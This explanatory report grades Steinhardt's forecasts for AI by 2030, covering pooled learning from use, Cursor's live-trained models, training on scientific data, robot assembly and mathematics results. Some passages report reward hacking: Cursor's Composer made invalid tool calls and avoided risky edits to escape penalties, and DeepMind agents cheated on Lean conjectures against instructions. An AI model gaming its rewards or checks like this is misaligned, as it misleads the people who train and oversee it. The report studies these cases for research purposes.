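Steinhardt based his expectation of a million copies on the training overhang, which gave 1.5 million, and on demand. ChatGPT had 13 million daily users in January 2023, and he assumed that each asked for a few minutes' worth of text a day, or about 50,000 person-days in total. He thought a similar product could plausibly grow 20-fold, to 250 million daily users and a million person-days of text a day.

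OpenAI publishes weekly user counts, which rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 1.2 billion in September and October 2026, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The best daily figure, from the consultancy Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026), is more than 390 million users in December 2025. Data from the market-research firm Sensor Tower, cited in Aigazine's *ChatGPT app pulls 400M daily users far outpacing Gemini*, put the app above 400 million soon afterwards. If either figure is roughly right, ChatGPT passed Steinhardt's level more than four years early.

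Daily use may have dipped since then. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) found that the ChatGPT app's daily users worldwide had fallen for three months in a row, and that its share among the seven largest chatbot apps fell from 73% to 57% between August 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI reported record daily use in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* but gave no number. Still, with 1.2 billion weekly users, ChatGPT would have fewer than 250 million daily users only if about a fifth or less of them used it on a typical day, and the 2025 figures suggest that more than two fifths do.

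Other companies also have enough users. According to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, Google's Gemini app and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, although monthly figures aren't comparable with weekly ones.

With 390 million users, ChatGPT would need to write about 1,400 words per user each day to produce a million person-days of text a day. OpenAI also sells other companies access to its models through its API. ICTbusiness' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time* reports API traffic of more than 15 billion tokens a minute, which amounts to 30 million person-days a day. Even if the models wrote only a tenth of those tokens, they would produce three million person-days a day, without counting ChatGPT. The third step of the argument therefore already holds.

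### What happens to the experience

A model can serve a million users without learning from them. AI products can appear to learn in several ways, but most of these leave the model unchanged.

| Kind of learning | What changes | Who benefits | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a context window | Only the text the model is working from | One user, for one session | None |
| Memory stored as text | A database outside the model | Usually one user or organisation | Until the next session |
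| Periodic retraining | The weights | Everyone | Months |
| Frequent training from live use | The weights | Everyone | Hours |

A context window is the text that a model can take into account at once. A model can learn a new rule from an example in that text and apply it immediately, but it can no longer use the rule once the text is gone. Memory features copy some of that text into storage. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, explains that Claude can look up stored notes about a user, but that its weights stay fixed after release.

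Copies can still pool experience if many of them read the same stored notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents with frozen weights that could draw on feedback from earlier work. On a block of 23 hard tasks, each attempted four times, Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 92 attempts on its own and in 22 with a stored memory. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 13 to 19. The block is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but the gains required no training. The notes have to fit in the context window along with the task, which limits how much experience a copy can use at once.

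Periodic retraining is the slow form of the pooling Steinhardt described. A developer can add months of user data to the next model, which then benefits every user. Even this may be less common than it sounds. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, writes that most other providers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label data, and release a new model every few months. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the experience that models accumulate in use as discarded.

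No leading general model is publicly known to update its weights continually from use. The clearest example of frequent training comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor.

### Cursor's two live-trained models

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept it by pressing a key. The company used reinforcement learning to make Tab show a suggestion only when it has a good chance of acceptance. In Jain's simplified example, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and nothing for staying silent. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for a suggestion is:

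0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The reward is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model does best by suggesting edits above that level and otherwise showing nothing.

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor needed one and a half to two hours to release a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and collect data for the next step. Speed matters because this kind of training works properly only on data from the current version of the model. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the gain in acceptance rate came from the model learning when to show nothing, which is useful but not a new skill.

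Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is a better test because it carries out whole tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle that can produce a new checkpoint every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests for regressions. In a comparison between groups of users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and Composer responded 10.3% faster.

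Each billion tokens equals 3.8 human-equivalent years, so a billion tokens every five hours comes to about 18 years a day. If "billions" means between two and nine, Composer trains on roughly 37 to 164 years of experience a day. Steinhardt guessed that GPT-4 could manage 125 years, and a constant growth rate from there to the forecast 2,500 would reach about 570 years a day in December 2026. Composer is probably below that, and some of its tokens may be text it read rather than wrote. But it shows that pooled learning works in a commercial product, for one kind of work and with small measured gains.

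### Why leading models stay fixed between releases

Training on new material tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the usual remedies into three types: mixing old data with the new, limiting changes to the weights that matter most for earlier skills, and adding capacity to the model. Low-rank adaptation, a popular technique, trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones frozen. According to Transformer, this works for small updates but can't handle larger changes in skill.

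The problem remains hard even at a small scale. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trains a model on just 20 facts, one after another, and tests whether it can still use the earlier ones as it learns more. The baseline is the original model with the relevant fact in its prompt. A million days of conversation would contain far more than 20 facts, although averaging many lessons in one batch should cause less interference than teaching them in sequence.

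Feedback from users is also hard to interpret. A program can check a mathematics answer, but a user who writes "shorter, please" might want shorter answers always, only in emails, or just this once. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) therefore separates two questions: what a model should learn from a reply, and when the lesson should apply. Some replies provide no reliable basis for a lasting change.

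Even a clear signal can reward the wrong behaviour. Cursor at first threw out sessions in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail in order to avoid a penalty. Jackson and colleagues say that real users help expose such tricks because a useless answer annoys them, whereas in a simulation it only raises the score. Users offer less protection when they like the bad behaviour, as they might with flattery.

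Pooling also creates a privacy problem. Since all copies have the same weights, anything a model memorises from one customer could appear in an answer to another. A company might take that risk with data about which code suggestions people accept, but not with its contracts or patient records. Removing names wouldn't always help, because the useful lesson may itself be a trade secret.

A changing model is also hard to test. Gabe Goodhart of IBM told an IBM publication that fixed weights help to build trust: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." Users could also deliberately teach a live model to misbehave. Cursor can check a coding model within its five-hour cycle, but a leading general model would also need tests for abilities such as hacking. Results for one day's weights might not apply to the next day's.

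### Moving lessons from the context into the weights

Several research groups are trying to make temporary learning permanent. One prominent method is on-policy self-distillation, which uses the same model as both student and teacher. The teacher sees the task together with extra context, such as a user's correction, while the student sees only the task. The student attempts the task, and training reduces the difference between the two sets of token probabilities:

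loss = KL(student without the context ‖ teacher with the context)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions give every token the same probability. If training succeeds, the model behaves as if the correction were in its context.

The method needs no program to mark the answer, and it provides a signal for every token instead of a single reward at the end. But the teacher has to draw the right lesson from the context, and if the student makes an early mistake in a long task, the teacher's guidance on later steps may be of little use. Malde (2026), in *Scaling up Continual Learning*, reports this kind of problem when agents use many tools in a row, as well as leaks of hints that only the teacher should have.

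*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* proposes a related loop for cases where the only feedback is text, such as an error message. The system extracts lessons from the model's attempts and trains them into the weights. The improved model then goes back into use and should produce better attempts to learn from.

Google has changed the structure of the model instead. Its Titans design, published in December 2024, adds a small memory network that updates its own weights when the text is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends this by letting different parts of a network change at different speeds. According to IBM, a prototype called Hope beat a standard transformer at predicting text and at common-sense questions, and was better than other designs at finding a detail in a long text. Goodhart did not think this solved the problem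 of forgetting. The results come from tests of a prototype, whereas Cursor has measured its method on paying customers.

### Whether longer contexts would be enough

Some researchers think developers don't need any of this. They think a model that can keep six months of work in its context window has learned the job, even if its weights haven't changed. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that models could transform society without human-like learning.

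In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, partly because of how much memory a model's context takes up. Using Meta's Llama 3 70B as his example, he calculates that a model stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token in its context. During training, it retains less than a tenth of a bit per token. Six months of full-time thought at Steinhardt's rate is about 30 million tokens, which would take up 9.6 terabytes for one worker, the combined memory of 120 of the larger A100 chips. The longest context windows that Transformer mentions hold about 2 million tokens, or less than three days of round-the-clock thought.

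Patel acknowledges that newer designs can compress this memory considerably, so the calculation isn't conclusive. He also argues that compression is part of learning. People get better at a job by keeping a few useful lessons and forgetting most of the details, and he thinks a model has to do something similar in its weights.

But he sees a serious difficulty with his own side's approach, which is that models learn quickly from a few examples in their context but very slowly through gradients. Tab needed hundreds of millions of requests a day to learn one thing, which edits people accept. A single office produces far less data, and much of what a new employee has to learn there is useless anywhere else. Pooling therefore works best for lessons that a great many users share.

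Company leaders have disagreed about how hard the problem is. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, shared Patel's concern. In August 2025 Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, but none has visibly arrived and the year is nearly over. Patel now expects that by the end of 2027 models will work beside a person for a week and then absorb the lessons if the person approves the result. That would bring pooled learning to leading models more than two years before 2030.

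### A million first days at work

A commenter on Steinhardt's post objected to calling this 2,500 years of learning. A person who studied for that long would look for gaps in their knowledge, pursue questions for years and connect what they found, while a chatbot answers whatever people ask. People also tend to ask about things they expect it to do well, so it gets little practice where it is weakest.

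Cursor's experience supports the last point. Besides sending broken requests, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It would have made fewer and fewer edits if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward. Learning from live use pushed the model away from difficult work, where it had the most to learn.

The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes a March 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik that makes a broader version of the objection. Toddlers choose what to pay attention to and switch between watching and trying things, while engineers make those choices for AI systems by collecting data and designing the training. The researchers propose adding a controller that would decide when and how a system learns.

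Time also limits pooling. If a million copies each work for one day, none of their combined experience shows how a project turns out after a year. Adding copies won't make a court case or a new business produce its result any sooner. Extra copies help most with skills that can be learned from many short encounters, including manipulation, as Steinhardt feared.

The objection is weaker for agents than it was for the chatbots of 2023. An agent can run an experiment, see it fail and try something else, which is a form of exploration. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work.

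The grade for this claim depends on whether Steinhardt was forecasting what a company could do with its copies or how leading models would actually learn. He seems to have meant the first, because he credited GPT-4 with 125 years of learning a day although its weights did not change in use. On that reading, OpenAI probably already has the million copies, but nobody has shown that updates at that scale would work. On the second reading, the claim is well behind schedule. A developer could change that before 2030 by updating a leading model daily from use and showing that it improved at a skill its users had not directly rewarded.

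## Checking the claim about new kinds of data and physical tasks

Leading models don't yet learn from use, so their knowledge still depends on the data developers collect before release. Steinhardt expected that data to include more unusual kinds by 2030, such as molecular structures, network traffic and brain scans.

He reasoned that customers would pay for a model that could explain a protein to them and edit it on request, and that developers would be running out of text while other kinds of data were plentiful. Telescopes would soon produce exabytes a day (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and gene sequencing already produced about a tenth of an exabyte. He thought a model trained on such data might form concepts that people lack.

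### What would count as a success

The claim needs a strict test, because good scientific models existed well before the forecast. AlphaFold, for example, already predicted the shapes of proteins. A product can combine language with scientific data in three ways:

- **General model trained on the data.** One set of weights handles the scientific data as well as ordinary questions, programming and so on.
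- **Separate scientific model.** A model specialises in one field, even if it accepts some instructions in plain language.
- **Tool use.** A general model sends the data to a scientific model and passes on the result.

Only a general model trained directly on new kinds of data, such as DNA sequences or signals from an instrument, would confirm the forecast. Text about biology would not count, since GPT-3 was already trained on plenty of it.

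The table shows four of the strongest cases from 2025 and 2026, which come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), *MIMIC* (2026), *Nahual* (Cheng, Müller and colleagues, 2026) and *AION-1* (2025).

| Model | Field | Weights | Training data | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro | Several sciences | 1 trillion | 6 trillion tokens of text and images, on top of an earlier model's training | General model trained on the data |
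| MIMIC | Biology | 1 billion | DNA, RNA and proteins, with text descriptions | Separate scientific model |
| Nahual | Chemistry | 1.6 billion | 250 million tokens covering 12 tasks | Separate scientific model |
| AION-1 | Astronomy | 0.3 to 3.1 billion | Over 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars | Separate scientific model |

### The one general model

Intern-S1-Pro was fairly close to the leading models of its time on general knowledge. It scored 86.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 85.9% for GPT-5.2 and 89.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It was weaker at programming, scoring 74.3% on a test where GPT-5.2 scored 87.7%. The laboratory built it by enlarging an earlier model. That model had trained on more than 2.5 trillion tokens of scientific data, according to *Intern-S1* (2025).

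Intern-S1-Pro scored 52.5 on Biology-Instruction, a test of predictions from DNA, RNA and protein sequences, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 10.2. The laboratory that developed Intern-S1-Pro reported these results itself and had trained the model on the test's accompanying data set. The gap therefore shows mainly that a general model can learn such tasks if a developer trains it on them.

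A comparison with a specialised model trained on the same data set is fairer. Intern-S1-Pro did better on 17 of the 21 tasks and averaged 52.5, against 39.2 for the specialised model. Almost half of the difference in averages came from two tasks, predicting how brightly proteins glow and classifying enzymes. On another task, sorting RNA molecules into families, Intern-S1-Pro scored 34.5, against the specialised model's 63.1.

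The laboratory credits the larger model and the joint training on general and scientific data, but it had also improved the training data, so the comparison can't separate these causes. *SciReasoner* (2025) provides some independent evidence that size helps. Its language model with 8 billion weights consistently beat a 1.7-billion version at predicting properties of molecules.

Intern-S1-Pro's developers put much of its scientific data into a form closer to ordinary language. They used templates to turn database entries about chemicals into sentences, and replaced some lists of numbers with descriptions of what the numbers meant. This makes the data easier for a language model to learn, but people have already chosen the concepts that describe it.

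Signals that change over time are an exception. A separate part of the network divides a recording into short segments, processes each one, then looks for patterns across them. It can take in recordings of up to a million steps, including EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity and are the nearest thing here to Steinhardt's brain scans. On what appear to be two astronomy tasks, the model scored 98.0 and 75.9 out of 100, while the best of four other general models scored 67.2 and 18.9. Those four were older or smaller models such as GPT-5-mini, so the result is weak evidence of how the best models would do.

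### Small models for molecules and stars

*MIMIC* reports that its model outperforms specialised models at predicting the properties of proteins, DNA and RNA. The model also uses plain-language descriptions of a cell or an experiment, and can design a protein to fit a desired surface. This is close to the product Steinhardt thought customers would want, but the model covers only one field.

Nahual was designed to deal with a weakness of general models, which read the position of an atom as a string of digits. The positions 9.99 and 10.00 are almost identical in space but share no digits in the same place, and a large molecule takes up a great many tokens. Nahual gives each atom a single token with two parts, the chemical element and a position in space. It predicts them in turn:

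p(next atom) = p(element | everything before) × p(position | everything before, element)

The model chooses the position by starting from random noise and refining it over 50 steps. One set of weights handles all 12 tasks. On a standard test of predicting crystal structures, Nahual matched 79.9% of the structures within 20 attempts, compared with 77.9% for a specialised model. But on two of three tasks that involved tracing how atoms move during reactions on a surface, it did worse than drawing a straight line between the starting and final positions.

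In astronomy, AION-1 was trained on five large sky surveys. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), a review, finds only a handful of pretrained models for each kind of astronomical data. The largest AION-1 model has less than 1/300 as many weights as Intern-S1-Pro, so astronomy's vast data has not yet led to models of comparable size.

### What leading models have trained on

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish a breakdown of their training data, so outsiders have to look to test scores for indirect evidence of whether any of their models was trained on large amounts of genetic or astronomical data.

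Cheng and colleagues compared Nahual with GPT-5.4 on predicting properties of small molecules. GPT-5.4's average error was five times larger than Nahual's for the band gap, an energy difference that affects how a molecule absorbs light, and nearly nine times larger for heat capacity. Its error was only a third larger for the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is spread. Nahual had been trained on such problems, whereas GPT-5.4 was given three examples before answering. The results suggest that OpenAI had not trained GPT-5.4 extensively for this work, though its training may still have included molecular data. They also don't show what the newer GPT-6 Astra has learned.

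Developers can avoid the problem by letting a general model call a scientific one. Cheng and colleagues say current agents connect language with chemistry this way. This arrangement weakens Steinhardt's commercial argument, because a customer can already ask questions in plain language and get a scientific model's prediction. But the general model receives only the answer, so it doesn't gain the intuitive grasp of proteins or stars that he had in mind.

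It is harder to test whether any model has formed a concept that people lack. Most benchmarks compare a model's predictions with measurements, calculations or labels that scientists already have. A perfect score would show that the model predicts known quantities well, perhaps by an unfamiliar method. Researchers would have stronger evidence if they found a previously unknown rule inside a model and could confirm it with a new experiment.

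### The shortage of text

Steinhardt's pessimistic case assumed that good text would run out in 2026 and that nothing could replace it, so training sets would reach only about 2.4 trillion tokens by 2030. By 2025, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 had already been trained on many times that amount, so this estimate was too low.

High-quality text may still have run out. A token count doesn't show how many of the tokens came from low-quality web pages, repeated documents or other models. Steinhardt relied on a projection that lower-quality web text would last beyond 2030, and he expected developers to find some use for it.

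The Shanghai laboratory made new training text from old material. Captions in scientific papers are usually short and discuss what a figure implies more than what it looks like, which limits their use for teaching a model to read images. The laboratory extracted figures from a huge collection of papers, had other models write detailed descriptions, and used a small model to remove bad ones. This produced about 270 billion tokens, equal to 4.5% of the 6 trillion in that stage of training.

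Reinforcement learning also let developers use more computation without more human-written text. The public evidence suggests that developers have dealt with the shortage mainly by generating data, and have had less need for data from telescopes and gene sequencers than Steinhardt expected. This weakens his second reason, but a company that wants to sell a model to biologists still has a reason to train it on biological data.

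### Whether different kinds of data reinforce one another

The researcher posting as xuan, who argued in 2023 that transformers learn shortcuts, also doubted that combining different kinds of data would help much. She agreed that it would let models automate more tasks, but saw no reason to expect the abilities to strengthen one another. She was underwhelmed by PaLM-E, a Google model that combined language and images with robot control.

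Later experiments with text and images support part of her view. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) trained models from scratch with different proportions of language data. As the language share rose from 0% to 80%, the models got steadily better at understanding images and also got better at generating them. But learning to generate images had little effect on other abilities.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found that adding visual data did little or no harm to a model's language skills. It also found that a varied mixture of data helped a model answer questions about pictures more than a larger amount of data made for that task. Even unlabeled video helped. So xuan was probably too pessimistic about what mixing data can do for visual tasks, but neither study shows that training on pictures makes a model much better at reasoning in words.

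It is uncertain whether the same would hold for genomes or spectra, which have less in common with everyday language. *Intern-S1-Pro* warns that simply mixing scientific and general data can cause negative transfer, where learning one thing makes a model worse at another. The developers reduced this by putting different instructions before each kind of data, so that the model could treat them as separate contexts. The need for this separation suggests that abilities do not easily reinforce one another.

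The data claim has one clear success under the strict test, from a laboratory outside the companies that make the strongest models. That is reasonable progress with more than three years left. But it covers only part of Steinhardt's list, and none of the four models in the table covers network traffic or machine code.

### The model Ferrari

Steinhardt gave a general-purpose model of 2030 a 40% chance of assembling a model Ferrari by itself. The task comes from a Metaculus question about the first general AI system. The system must follow written instructions to build a 1:8 model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or do something equivalent, using suitable robot hardware. One successful demonstration is enough. It must also pass a two-hour conversation test against human judges and reach high scores on exam questions and programming problems.

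In late October 2026, the median date on Metaculus for meeting all the conditions was 8 November 2030, with half of the forecast probability between March 2028 and October 2036. Meeting all the conditions includes building the Ferrari, so if the forecasters are consistent, they give at least a 50% chance that a robot will build it by that date, somewhat more than Steinhardt did. However, the median had been October 2032 only three months earlier, and some forecasters may have given little thought to the robot.

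On a similar Metaculus question, *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, a far smaller group of 19 forecasters gave a similar answer, with a median date of August 2030. They listed the need to handle several components with millimetre precision as a reason for delay.

Robots were a long way from either task at the start of 2026. Rivière and Denain (2026) put furniture assembly in the lowest of their five categories of progress in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI. In the closest demonstration they found, a robot at Berkeley held planks in place while a person drove in all the screws. The robot could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles.

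Other robots have shown some of the finer skills needed to build a model car. One plugged in four types of rigid connector without a failure, taking 27 seconds for each. A Physical Intelligence robot took about five times as long as a person to unlock a door with a key, and the company's robots succeeded only about 52% of the time across a set of similarly difficult tasks. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability for humanoid robots that plug flexible cables into battery packs.

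Even a 99% success rate per step may be too low for a long assembly. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the build, the chance of finishing is *p*^*n*, or about 13% for a 200-step kit at 99%. If the robot can notice each failure and try again once without damaging anything, the chance rises to 98%. Recovering from mistakes could therefore matter more than making fewer of them. In an early sign that robots can do this, one from SkildAI corrected earphones that it had lined up badly with their charging case.

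Robotics developers have also moved towards more general models. Toyota's research institute compared a pretrained robot model, adapted to each task, with models trained for one task only. Across 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, the pretrained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all tasks. Still, the hardest tasks required extra training, and Rivière and Denain found few demonstrations of robots coping with unfamiliar objects.

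A grader may also have to decide what counts as a general-purpose model. The robotics company Figure already uses OpenAI's models for some of its robots' reasoning. If a language model read the Ferrari's instructions and a separate model controlled the hands, the combined system might meet Metaculus' conditions, but it would fail the strict test used above for scientific data. For now, 40% still looks reasonable. The demonstrations from early 2026 alone would justify a lower figure, but a robot needs to succeed only once, and developers have until 2030 to build one that can drive the screws itself.

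## Grading the mathematics forecasts

Steinhardt predicted that GPT-2030 would "outcompete most professional mathematicians". He cited two Metaculus forecasts with specific dates, both of which have come true early, and proposed his own test for 2030.

| Claim | Forecast | Outcome | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% on the MATH benchmark | By 2025 | 94.8% in September 2024 | OpenAI |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2028 | July 2025 | The Olympiad's own graders for Google, former medallists for OpenAI |
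| Beating the median mathematician at UC San Diego on five random theorems | 50% chance for a model of 2030 | Nobody has run the test | No one yet |

### From competition problems to open ones

The best MATH score was 69.6% in mid-2023. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 passed the forecast level a little over a year later, on a sample of 500 problems from the test. Since then, leading models have scored too close to the maximum for their MATH results to show meaningful differences between them.

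The Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each, and contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems within those limits and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's for the company. Google's result alone settles the claim, three years before the Metaculus date. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that several AI systems scored a perfect 42 in 2026, but it names neither the systems nor the graders, so those scores remain unconfirmed.

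FrontierMath Tier 4 is much harder. Epoch AI built it from research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of problems across all FrontierMath tiers. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version in September. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but the corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best model at launch would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

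Astra did far worse on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, solving 2 of 68 within a fixed budget set by Epoch AI. Every FrontierMath problem already had a known answer, but some of the Erdős problems may be beyond any known method. Mathematicians had not solved any of the 68, so Astra's 3% score is hard to compare with a professional's.

### The combinatorics test

Steinhardt's own test takes its theorems from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. Most of the San Diego faculty work in other fields, so the median professor would probably do much worse than a specialist in combinatorics. The format also helps the model, because a published theorem is almost certainly true, while a mathematician working on an open problem may spend months trying to prove something false.

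A grader would have to settle several details that Steinhardt left out. The theorems should be newer than the model's training data, and the model should have no internet access, or it could simply repeat the published proof. Everyone needs the same definitions and a time limit. Five theorems are also too few. If the median professor proves two of them and the model can prove 60% of the journal's theorems, the model would prove more than the professor only 68% of the time. Fifty theorems would give a much more reliable result.

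The nearest existing test is First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems whose authors had already solved them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes its attempts at all ten with an internal model in February. The organisers wanted to see whether AI systems could produce correct, checkable proofs, not to compare them with a faculty. OpenAI noted that such answers are hard to mark without experts. Anyone running Steinhardt's test would have the same difficulty unless a computer could check the proofs.

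### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs as code. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, an author writes the numbers as 2*k* and 2*m*, gives *k* + *m* as half of the sum, and cites the rule that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*). A small core program checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Authors can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry", so anyone checking a finished proof also confirms that it has no gaps or added axioms.

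Writing formal proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, says it was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) presented a system for Lean that solved, among other problems, two adapted from the Olympiad. In 2023, Steinhardt listed autoformalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into formal code, among the easy improvements still available. By 2026, OpenAI could produce a formal proof of a major research result in 17 hours.

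A successful check shows that the formal theorem follows from the axioms. People still have to make sure that the formal theorem means the same as the one they care about. The check also doesn't show that an accompanying proof in English is right, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate with a simple example. They asked Astra to turn a faulty proof into Lean. The theorem was that

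x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1

The theorem was true, but the written proof incorrectly factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. Astra returned valid code based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

### Why mathematics moved early

Automatic checking gives reinforcement learning a reliable reward and lets a model attempt a proof hundreds of times without anyone reading the failures. When many agents work on one problem, each can also build on another's checked result without going through the proof.

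Epoch AI found that progress accelerated when reasoning models appeared, which fits this explanation. One of the measures on which progress sped up was an index combining MATH's hardest problems, FrontierMath and competition questions. But developers had also targeted mathematics, so how much of the gain came from checkability can't be determined from the data.

Lean was only part of the reason. Many of the benchmark questions need only a numerical answer, and the systems that won gold in 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Formal proof matters more for research, where there is no answer key and few people are qualified to check the work. It also guards against cheating by the models. The Next Web reports that when DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean, 14% cheated despite instructions not to.

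### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an unreleased model had proved that such a singularity can form, and released a written proof and Lean code.

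The institute's problem has four versions. A solver can prove either that flows without an outside force always stay smooth (A or B) or that a flow can break down when a smooth outside force is allowed (C or D). OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, which would leave open whether flows without an outside force always stay smooth.

The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. By OpenAI's count, the work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, or nearly 500 human-equivalent years at Steinhardt's rate. People steered the effort throughout. OpenAI's staff chose the Millennium problems after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of them, and assigned different versions of Navier–Stokes to different groups of agents. They moved more agents to Navier–Stokes after a smaller group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. They also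 used another AI tool to collect each group's best ideas, which they then passed to the other groups.

The formal proof is more secure than the written one. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but they found that it does not follow OpenAI's 166-page paper. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound on the pressure by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the code doesn't verify the written proof, but they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

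Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation of mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their argument covers all possible texts, including hopelessly ambiguous ones. A mathematician can still compare a single paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

People have been slow to check OpenAI's proof. The mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said in September that he didn't think anyone had completely verified it, as reported in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the first two follow-up papers assumed the result was correct and examined what it depends on. A later two-part work, ending with *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), addresses the same problem and cites OpenAI's manuscript.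 OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize, which requires a solution to appear in an approved journal and then survive a waiting period.

### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, or about one family for every eleven problems. The number of problems is useful to a grader because OpenAI hasn't always provided it. When the company published ten results by Astra in the summer, Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success.

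The claims include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took ChatGPT Pro about three hours of thinking on average. OpenAI said that "many" of the proofs have Lean versions and warned that the others might contain errors.

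OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because a sign error in one also undermined the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that counts only the problems found soon after publication. An independent advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI had consulted about the release, has not endorsed the results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

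Three weeks later OpenAI announced three more major results:

- **The Kakeya conjecture.** This concerns how little space a needle needs in order to point in every direction. OpenAI says its model proved the conjecture in any number of dimensions, and released a Lean version.
- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** Hundreds of papers rely on this assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems. OpenAI says its model disproved it, and also released Lean code. Three specialists are leading an outside check, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи*.
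- **Yang–Mills theory.** Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI says its model proved that the theory exists in a strict mathematical sense, which is one of the two parts of another Millennium problem.

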